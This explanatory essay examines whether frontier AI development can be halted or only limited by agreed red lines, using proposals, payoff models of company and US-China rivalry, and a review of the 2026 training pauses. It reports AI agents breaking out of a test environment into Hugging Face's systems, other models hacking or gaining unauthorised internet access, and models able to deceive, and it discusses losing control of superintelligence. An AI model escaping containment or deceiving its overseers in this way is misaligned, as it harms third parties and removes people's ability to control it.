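# Can advanced AI development be halted, or only bounded by agreed red lines?

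## The question and its terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A small number of companies, mainly in the United States and China, do that work, and many people inside and outside those companies think it could end badly. Some of them think governments can stop frontier development, either for good or until it is safe. Others think competition and money rule out a stop, so the most the world can get is agreement on red lines, which are things AI must never do or be able to do.

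Both ideas reached governments in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress across the industry, including at his own company. Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. By late November, though, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls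 for AI guardrails in new essay* that power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. Two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, have used the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) to ask governments for an agreement by the end of 2026, now less than four weeks away.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they hold what the model has learned. A training process feeds the model examples and adjusts the weights when it makes mistakes. Programmers do not write the model's abilities by hand, and training sometimes produces new abilities that nobody predicted.

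The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and gains broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months and requires computing power, or "compute", from tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model, partly with hand-picked examples and partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This stage needs less compute and more human labour. Developers then build the model into a usable system, adding web access, filters and "scaffolding", software that lets the model plan and act as an agent. Finally, they deploy it to their own staff or to outside customers, and some publish the weights for anyone to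 download. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

So a halt could apply to several different things. Pre-training is probably the easiest to see from outside, because it uses so many chips for so long. But according to the same report, gains since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more compute while they answer. A rule that banned only large pre-training runs would still allow both. No halt could undo past releases, because nobody can recall weights that a developer has already published.

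AI's role in AI research complicates the question further. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, with less and less human involvement. A company can therefore use a finished model to help build its successor, even if it never sells the model.

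### Halt, pause and pacing

A halt stops frontier AI development with no fixed end date, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. A pause is a stop of limited length or scope, after which work resumes. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities. In Amodei's words, it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

People often use these terms interchangeably, so it helps to ask what any proposal would stop, who would have to stop, for how long, and what would trigger the start and end.

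A halt could apply to training, research, release or chip production. A company that only withholds a model from release can still use it internally. If training is banned but chip factories keep running, the stock of compute grows, and work could later restart on a larger scale. Research is the hardest of the four to contain, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model requires. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, raise this problem and would have a halt cover all dangerous activity, potentially including pre-training, post-training and deployment. They would still rely mainly on controlling chips, because large numbers of them are detectable and the supply chain is concentrated.

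Barnett and Scher distinguish a short-term pause of months to years from a long-term moratorium that might last decades. They want the pause in order to buy time, because the infrastructure for a lasting moratorium will not be ready when the world decides it needs one.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes restraint by one actor from restraint by several together. A company that is ahead can "burn a lead", slowing down to work on safety without falling behind. It can also drop out of the race and accept falling behind. Neither needs anyone else's consent, but a company can burn a lead only until rivals catch up, and if it drops out, the companies still racing continue to create the danger it wanted to avoid. Countries face a similar choice. Barnett and Scher think the United States could pause alone for a while if its lead over China were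 large enough, but would otherwise need to include China from the start.

A stop may begin on an agreed date, after an accident, or when a model reaches some measured level of capability. These triggers get too little attention, and the condition for ending a stop matters at least as much. Sanders and Casar's bill would pause advanced AI until a new federal agency is running and has set rules and review procedures. Barnett and Scher would wait until the field has justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. A determined government could meet the administrative condition fairly quickly, while the scientific one might take decades. The bill's "pause" is strictly a halt too, since it has no fixed end date.

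Anthropic's most recent slowdown shows how the four answers combine. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the company's announcement that it had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its goals match what people intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz reported that Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier-advancing model in research on making later models more capable.

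| Measure | What stops | For how long | Who stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Halt proposed at MIRI, Barnett and Scher's institute | Dangerous frontier development and deployment | Possibly decades | All countries | Justified confidence in safety |
| "Pause" in the superintelligence bill | Development of advanced AI | No fixed date | Developers under US law | A working agency with rules in place |
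| Anthropic's delayed training run | Pre-training of one model | At least six weeks | One company | Better security and alignment |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new model in capabilities research | 14 days per model | One company | The calendar |

The delay is a pause in the narrow sense that one stage of one company's work stops and then resumes. Amodei (2026) announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but the same essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two positions are consistent if "AI development" means the whole enterprise, since he is using a small pause as a way of pacing.

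### Red lines and their neighbours

A red line is an agreed limit on what AI may do, be able to do or be used for, and nobody may cross it, whatever the benefit. The Global Call's organisers sort their examples into limits on use, which bind people and organisations, and limits on behaviour, which concern what the systems can do. Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions is a limit on use, and the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control of those decisions.

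A threshold is a measurable level of capability, risk or computing power that triggers a stated duty when a model or developer reaches it. OpenAI's safety framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities, has one for cyberattacks. If a model reaches a critical level of offensive skill, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company can reach that level without breaking its commitment, as long as it then stops. The commitments that leading companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 work the same way. The companies promised to name the levels at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", an exception that a true red line does not allow.

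A safeguard is a measure that makes harm less likely, such as a filter that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Users can sometimes get around a filter by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, and a filter may fail without anyone having broken an agreement.

General principles set an aim without specifying what would violate it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, for instance, aims for systems compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Two governments could sincerely endorse that aim and still disagree about whether a given system complies. Despite its name, the "termination principle" on the Global Call's list is a proposed red line, because it would forbid the development of any system that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of it.

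### Five positions

Most proposals in the debate come close to one of five positions.

1. **Permanent prohibition of superintelligence.** Sanders and Casar would forbid anyone to develop or deploy it, with prison terms of up to 20 years, and would have the United States seek the same ban worldwide. Other advanced AI could continue once federal rules were in place.
2. **A halt until safety is shown.** Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, want a worldwide moratorium on dangerous frontier AI because they think the present course could well end in human extinction. They see too little political will for it today, so their immediate request is that governments build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop.
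3. **Pacing.** Amodei wants independent evaluators working inside each company, limits on the rate of progress that democratic countries coordinate among themselves, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Training would go on throughout, at a rate that gives safety work time to keep up.
4. **Red lines without a halt.** The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* want a binding international agreement on prohibitions, with independent verification, and expect safe innovation to continue inside those limits. They endorse no specific line and leave the wording to scientists and diplomats.
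5. **No special restraint.** President Donald Trump treats AI as a race and opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" it. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, in remarks quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Trump's position leaves room for voluntary measures. In late September he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

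Some people combine several of these. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations for an international slowdown would follow. If they failed and China seemed set on racing, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

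The proposed ban on superintelligence and the campaign for red lines also have more in common than their names suggest. A red line can limit what AI is able to do, so a ban on superintelligence can be written as a red line. Roll Call described the bill's supporters as "drawing a line in the sand". The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the ability to modify their own functions. The Global Call's examples include restrictions similar to both.

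Whether a red line amounts to a halt depends on where it is drawn and which activity it covers. A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions would not stop any training run. But Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, a much lower bar than the word usually implies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that leading models already match or exceed experts on standardised tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects. On a strict reading, a red line at superintelligence as Sanders and Casar define it could therefore stop most frontier development at once.

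## Competition between AI companies

The most familiar argument against a halt starts from the companies themselves. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Each company gains by advancing, whatever its rivals do.
2. A company that stops alone loses ground and makes the world little safer.
3. No company can bind the others.
4. Therefore no company will stop.

People inside the companies make much the same argument. July's *Pacing the Frontier* statement, reprinted in Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, says that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

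Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the companies' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by defecting. Whether that label fits depends on how bad the companies think an accident would be.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each must choose whether to hold (stop advancing) or advance. The numbers are illustrative. If both hold, each gets 6. If only one advances, it gets 9 and the other gets 0. If both advance, each gets 4, because they spend heavily just to stay level.

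Every company that advances lowers both companies' payoffs by an amount c, because it makes an accident more likely and an accident hurts both.

| | B holds | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −c, B gets 9 − c |
| **A advances** | A gets 9 − c, B gets −c | A gets 4 − 2c, B gets 4 − 2c |

If B holds, A is choosing between 6 and 9 − c, so advancing is better when c is below 3. If B advances, A is choosing between −c and 4 − 2c, so advancing is better when c is below 4. B's choices are the same, which leaves three cases:

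- **c below 3.** Each company advances whatever the other does. With c at 2, both end up with 0 when they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a bare promise to hold is worth little because each company does better by breaking it.
- **c between 3 and 4.** Each company holds if the other holds and advances if the other advances. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both holding is stable, but so is both advancing.
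- **c above 4.** Each company holds whatever the other does.

In the middle case, A's choice depends on how much it trusts B. Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding. If B holds, A gains c − 3 by holding rather than advancing. If B advances, A loses 4 − c by holding. So A should hold when p(c − 3) > (1 − p)(4 − c), which simplifies to p > 4 − c. A must be more than 80% sure that B will hold if c is 3.2, but only more than 20% sure if c is 3.8. A modest rise in the perceived danger can therefore make up for a lot of distrust.

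The companies may also disagree about c. If A thinks it is 5 and B thinks it is 1, A will hold and B will advance, exposing A to the danger it was worried about.

The example assumes that A's share of the danger disappears when A holds, which makes stopping alone look better. Suppose instead that one advancing company creates the whole danger, d, and a second adds nothing. If B advances, A gets −d by holding and 4 − d by advancing, so A should advance however large d is. If B holds, A should hold as long as d is above 3. There is no longer any level of danger at which a company should stop alone, but a joint stop is stable whenever d is above 3.

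This second version is closer to the original argument, and I think it explains something that puzzles outsiders.

 

*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He still works there, which is consistent for someone who expects rivals to create the same danger anyway. Someone with that expectation also has a strong reason to want all the companies to stop together.

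### What a company gains by advancing

Good commercial evidence supports the first premise. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, partly because of demand for its coding tools. Customers can move to a rival with a better model. Once AI does a large share of AI research, a company with a better model can also build the next one faster.

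The weak part of the premise is "whatever its rivals do", which holds in the example only while c is low. The events of summer 2026 seem to have raised the companies' estimates of c. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". In his September essay, Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

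Amodei also thinks that caution can benefit a company, and he calls this the "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

This probably spreads some safety practices. It seems less likely to get a rival to leave the race, since the recruits in question all want to work at a frontier company. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's practices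 "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think spreading them justifies speeding up the race to superintelligence.

### What one company's stop achieves

How much ground a company loses depends on how long it stops. Amodei says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the leader would probably lose its place if it stopped for a year, but might keep it if it stopped for a few weeks. Anthropic revealed around the start of September that it had paused some training for several weeks. About two weeks later, Karpf (2026) still judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race.

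The other half of the premise, that one company stopping alone makes the world little safer, is more contested. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's training delay, defends it with rough numbers. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if someone else does. Dropping out would then lower the chance by 20 percentage points, so it would make sense for Anthropic to ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone.

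The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends entirely on the inputs. Any company that believes it is more careful than its rivals will reach the same answer, and they cannot all be right. The calculation also assumes the race would continue unchanged without Anthropic. But if being ahead accelerates the field, as Amodei says, a leader that stops should slow it at least somewhat, because rivals would have less reason to hurry and one fewer product to match. Nobody has a good estimate of how large this effect would be.

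### Attempts to move together

No AI company can order another to stop, but companies can make agreements with each other or ask a government to impose rules on all of them. People have tried to get them to act together since at least 2023.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No leading developer paused in response, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, founded his own AI company that year.

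Amodei thinks a pause made little sense with earlier models because there was no good use for the time. Those models could not act coherently as agents, or deceive or hack to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do show these behaviours, and he now believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

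Conditional pauses had support even in those early years. *Coordinated Pausing*, which proposes a scheme for developers to pause together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But it is much harder for a laboratory to pause first than to support a rule that applies to every laboratory.

*Pacing the Frontier* made a smaller request. Its signatories asked for government help in building the tools to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down. A copy of the list of signatories from 28 July, the day of publication, has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total reached 1,224 by the next day.

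Only 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind signed the statement, according to a count Mowshowitz quotes, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. But the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

The signatories did not all want the same thing. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight a permanent pause. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the policy analyst Peter Wildeford said that many signatories he had talked to wanted only the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

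Mowshowitz thought this breadth was the statement's strength, since people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement understated the risks. He argued that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. The statement is fairly weak evidence about a halt, because signing it committed nobody to anything. But it does suggest that many people in the industry see coordination as the obstacle, as participants in an assurance game would.

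Amodei went further on 12 September by calling for slower progress now. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step of his plan, which is to have outside evaluators work inside the company. They would have the same access as the company's risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman and Musk both endorsed the call the same day. Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Berkowitz noted that Anthropic is a major customer for his data-centre capacity.

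In the worked example, evaluators would raise p, because each company would have better grounds for believing that the other was holding. They could also help in the prisoner's dilemma if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. A company has less to gain from cheating if it knows its rivals will notice and resume work. That threat won't deter cheating if a single burst of it produces a lead nobody can close, and recursive self-improvement makes such a lead more plausible.

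Antitrust law complicates the plan's second step, coordination among companies in democratic countries, because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports Altman's position that OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, because a company can improve its own safeguards without permission, although a joint limit on the speed of progress may require it.

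So the third premise is mostly true of companies acting alone, but it doesn't cover governments. The US government could bind every company under its jurisdiction, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers tentative proposals for such domestic regulation. It wouldn't bind Chinese developers, which limits how much American companies could slow down.

### "Agree not to build it"

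David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI do not need the government's help to slow the frontier, because they are the frontier and can slow it whenever they like. In September he told them that the simplest way to avoid superintelligence was to "agree not to build it" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He opposed an antitrust waiver, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and any approval process that would supersede product liability. He argued that liability and market pressure already discipline them.

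Sacks is right that no law forces a company to train its next model, but a company that is free to stop still has reasons not to stop alone. In the example, companies hold without outside help only if they put c above 4, or if they put it between 3 and 4 and trust each other enough. Sacks's wording also creates a difficulty for him, because an agreement between competitors not to build something might need the waiver he opposes.

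If a company that advances must also expect to pay L in damages to outsiders, advancing is worth L less to it, and the thresholds of 3 and 4 apply to c + L instead of c alone. Large enough damages could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, or make holding the better choice whatever rivals do. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and no court will award damages after human extinction, so liability deters least in the cases that most worry supporters of a halt. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

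Sacks also accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, that is, of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya made a similar charge about the September essay, which he read as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. According to Kahn, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose measures that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to cutting-edge models.

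Kahn adds that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite plenty of regulation, though he concedes that large chains probably comply more easily. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) answers the charge by saying that he works at Google, signed the statement because he agreed with it, and believes that everyone he knows who signed was sincere.

A person can sincerely believe in a rule that also helps their employer. Exemptions for small companies address the complaint about compliance costs, but a slowdown that applies equally to all the leading companies would also tend to preserve their ranking. Amodei himself presents gaining time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" as a benefit of coordinated pacing. Karpf points out that Anthropic is ahead, but his conclusion is the opposite of Sacks's. He thinks regulation can change companies' incentives,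 and that Amodei should not be the one to set the pace.

### The pauses of 2026

Meanwhile the two companies did stop, four times, for short periods and in part.

| Company | When | What stopped | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, disclosed in August | Some training | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, disclosed around 1 September | Training of unreleased models | Two incidents involving its own models |
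| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic | At least six weeks, November to January | Pre-training of its next model | Better security and alignment, with no incident |

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) covers the first two. OpenAI gave the dates of its autumn pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In mid-August, after the first two-week pause, some of its largest training runs were still on hold while it put new controls in place.

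The summer pauses came close together without any public agreement between the companies. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon wondered whether they were a success for *Pacing the Frontier*, and hoped that next time companies would act before an incident. The simpler explanation is that both companies' models had just broken into other people's systems. In terms of the example, c had gone up for both companies at once. Anthropic's latest delay is the only one that fits Roon's hope for action before an incident.

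That six-week delay probably does little to slow dangerous AI. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's modelling gives a median slowdown of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because staff can still run experiments, improve algorithms and use existing models while one pre-training run waits.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research would slow AI progress more if it applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. Lifland's median estimate is that the wait would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes for the industry would increase those delays to about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

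Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay a later milestone, superintelligence, by 37 days, and that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. Researchers lose fairly little because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the longer delay is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. These estimates do not independently confirm Lifland's, because both come from the AI Futures Project's model. A different model of how AI speeds up research could give quite different numbers.

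Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after reading the 14-day commitment. He thinks the driver needs to stop.

There is also some doubt about how much the November delay set Anthropic back. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pre-training and moved its computers to post-training, as it might have done anyway. Someone replied that a false public claim on this scale would invite a whistleblower. RogerDearnaley pointed to other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Outsiders cannot easily settle this without the company's records.

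The pauses disprove the strongest form of the original argument's conclusion, because companies under intense competition have stopped important work without a law, a treaty or a promise from their rivals. But none of the completed pauses lasted more than several weeks, and the leading companies are a few months apart, so none seriously tested whether a company would be willing to fall behind. The pauses are therefore good evidence that companies can make short, partial stops, but very little evidence about a halt. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the changes were a good first step, but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

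Amodei has made one promise that goes beyond pacing. He writes that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". The promise does not depend on what rivals do, so it corresponds to the case where c is above 4. For now, Anthropic would have to make that judgement itself, while its revenue was growing and its competitors were a few months behind.

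## Rivalry between the United States and China

Some people who accept that AI is dangerous still oppose a halt because no American law can bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or other Chinese developers. They expect very advanced AI to bring military and economic power to whichever country has it first. If the leading country stops while its rival continues, the rival will catch up and then overtake it. So a country acting alone can delay only by the length of its lead without falling behind, and any longer delay needs its rival's agreement.

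Amodei estimates that US companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The democratic countries in his plan to pace AI development could therefore coordinate without China only while that lead lasts.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the United States leads by six months, meaning the best Chinese models today match the best American models from six months ago. If American developers stop and Chinese developers keep their pace, the lead shrinks by a month every month.

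Chinese developers might not keep their pace throughout a long pause, though. A developer that is behind can copy existing methods and results, but once it catches up, it has nobody left to copy. The last column of the table halves the rate of Chinese progress at that point, purely as an illustration.

| US lead at the start | Length of US pause | Result if China keeps its pace | Result if China slows by half once level |
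|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | Level | Level |
| 12 months | 6 months | US 6 months ahead | US 6 months ahead |
| 6 months | 24 months | China 18 months ahead | China 9 months ahead |
| 12 months | 24 months | China 12 months ahead | China 6 months ahead |

By Amodei's estimate, the United States could pause for six months without falling behind, though it might have no lead left at the end. It would fall behind during a 24-month pause on either assumption.

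Slowing down uses up a lead more gradually than stopping does. If American developers worked at three-quarters of their normal speed, they would lose three months a year, and a six-month lead would last two years. The total delay would still be limited to six months, but the country could spread it over the period when safety researchers can use it best.

The arithmetic leaves out two opposing factors. When AI speeds up AI research, a six-month lead represents a wider gap in ability, so losing it matters more. But a country that falls behind in models still has its chips. The United States could resume from behind with far more compute than China and might well catch up, unless China had used its lead to gain an irreversible advantage. The argument against a long pause therefore depends heavily on whether such an advantage exists.

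### The lead in chips and the lead in models

In May, four months before Amodei called for slower progress, Anthropic published its view of the competition in *2028* (2026). The paper puts American models "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones but describes such estimates as uncertain.

The lead in chips is much larger. Anthropic cites an analysis of production plans which projects that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as its American counterpart, Nvidia, in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study that Anthropic cites estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls, which limit the chips Chinese firms can buy.

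It is odd that such a large advantage in chips has bought such a small one in models. Anthropic credits Chinese laboratories with world-class researchers, but thinks they have stayed close mainly through two workarounds:

- **Getting American chips anyway.** Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which the controls did not reach because they covered the sale of chips and not remote access.
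- **Distillation.** A laboratory opens thousands of fraudulent accounts with an American AI company, collects its model's answers in bulk and trains a model of its own to imitate them.

Anthropic sells the models in question and wants stricter controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. But some of its evidence comes from Chinese sources, including an article in a state-owned outlet calling distillation a "back door" that China's laboratories depend on.

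If the explanation is right, it weakens the case against slowing down. American companies would be setting the pace for both countries, so a pause in America would eventually slow China too. The slowdown would come late, because Chinese laboratories could keep learning from existing American models until they caught up. It might come sooner if American companies also kept their newest models private. Anthropic concludes instead, from the same facts, that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed both channels.

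On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the second-tier Nvidia chips they may still buy, because China is trying to build its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind".

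If the new controls work, they should lengthen the American lead, which would allow the United States to pause for longer on its own. They also give China less reason to trust an American offer to slow down together.

### What China is trying to win

The argument against an American pause holds only if China would use the pause to reach superintelligence first. China's AI policy gives some reason to doubt this. Its main programme, AI+, aims to spread AI through the economy and the state, and Beijing also prioritises "embodied intelligence", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. A government that mainly wants AI in factories and offices has less to lose from a ban on superintelligence than one whose strategy depends on building it.

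Anthropic sees the same policies as a threat. It says that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories trying to build the most advanced AI, and that Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips. Anthropic fears that China could gain more from slightly weaker models by using them more widely.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes that last step in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. His research points to a "diffusion deficit", meaning that China is weak at getting new technology into general use. For instance, Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has large providers such as Alibaba Cloud. If Ding is right, China has made wide use a priority partly because it has trouble achieving it.

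It is unclear what Chinese leaders would do if American companies stopped developing advanced AI. Chinese laboratories would probably keep improving their models whatever the official strategy, because they compete with one another as American companies do. But an American pause would not automatically lead China to start a crash programme for superintelligence, and Beijing might see little reason to start one if the United States had verifiably stopped pursuing it.

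### Whether a race can be won

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants the assumptions of people who want to race and argues that racing is still a mistake.

They identify two assumptions behind the case for racing to build superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, including the power to defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. If either assumption is false, a state has no urgent need to build superintelligence first. If both are true, a state that races must overcome three dangers in turn.

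The first danger of a race is war. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a strong motive to attack data centres or chip factories before the leader finishes its AI project, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike. Secrecy is unlikely to prevent this, because a project of that size is hard to hide. A rival that can steal the work may not need to attack, but then the leader gains no advantage from the race. The rival may also hold off if it thinks it can still win, but only in a close race, which leaves neither side time to spare for safety.

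A state that avoids war may still lose control of the AI it builds. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that if AI does give a decisive advantage, as assumed, losing control becomes both more likely and worse. A system that could overpower every army could also overpower its makers. To get so far ahead of every rival, it would have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways to control it.

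The last danger is that an American project meant to protect democracy from authoritarian rule could end democracy in the United States. Whoever controlled such a system would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as over China, and could stage a coup.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game, in which each side holds if it expects the other to. Their illustrative payoffs for one state are below. (Read in the usual order, their own table swaps the 2 and the 0. The version here matches their description.)

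| | Rival holds | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival holds. Holding is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a state should hold whenever p is above about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think the means of checking an agreement could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough.

That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for being left behind, which is only slightly worse than the payoff for an open race. People who want to race regard being left behind as close to the worst possible outcome. If its payoff is −10 instead, a state needs to be 58% sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself.

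Katzke and Futerman give an even more demanding example, in which the American government sees a 10% chance of disaster if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If the government considers a Chinese success as bad as that disaster, it will build. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

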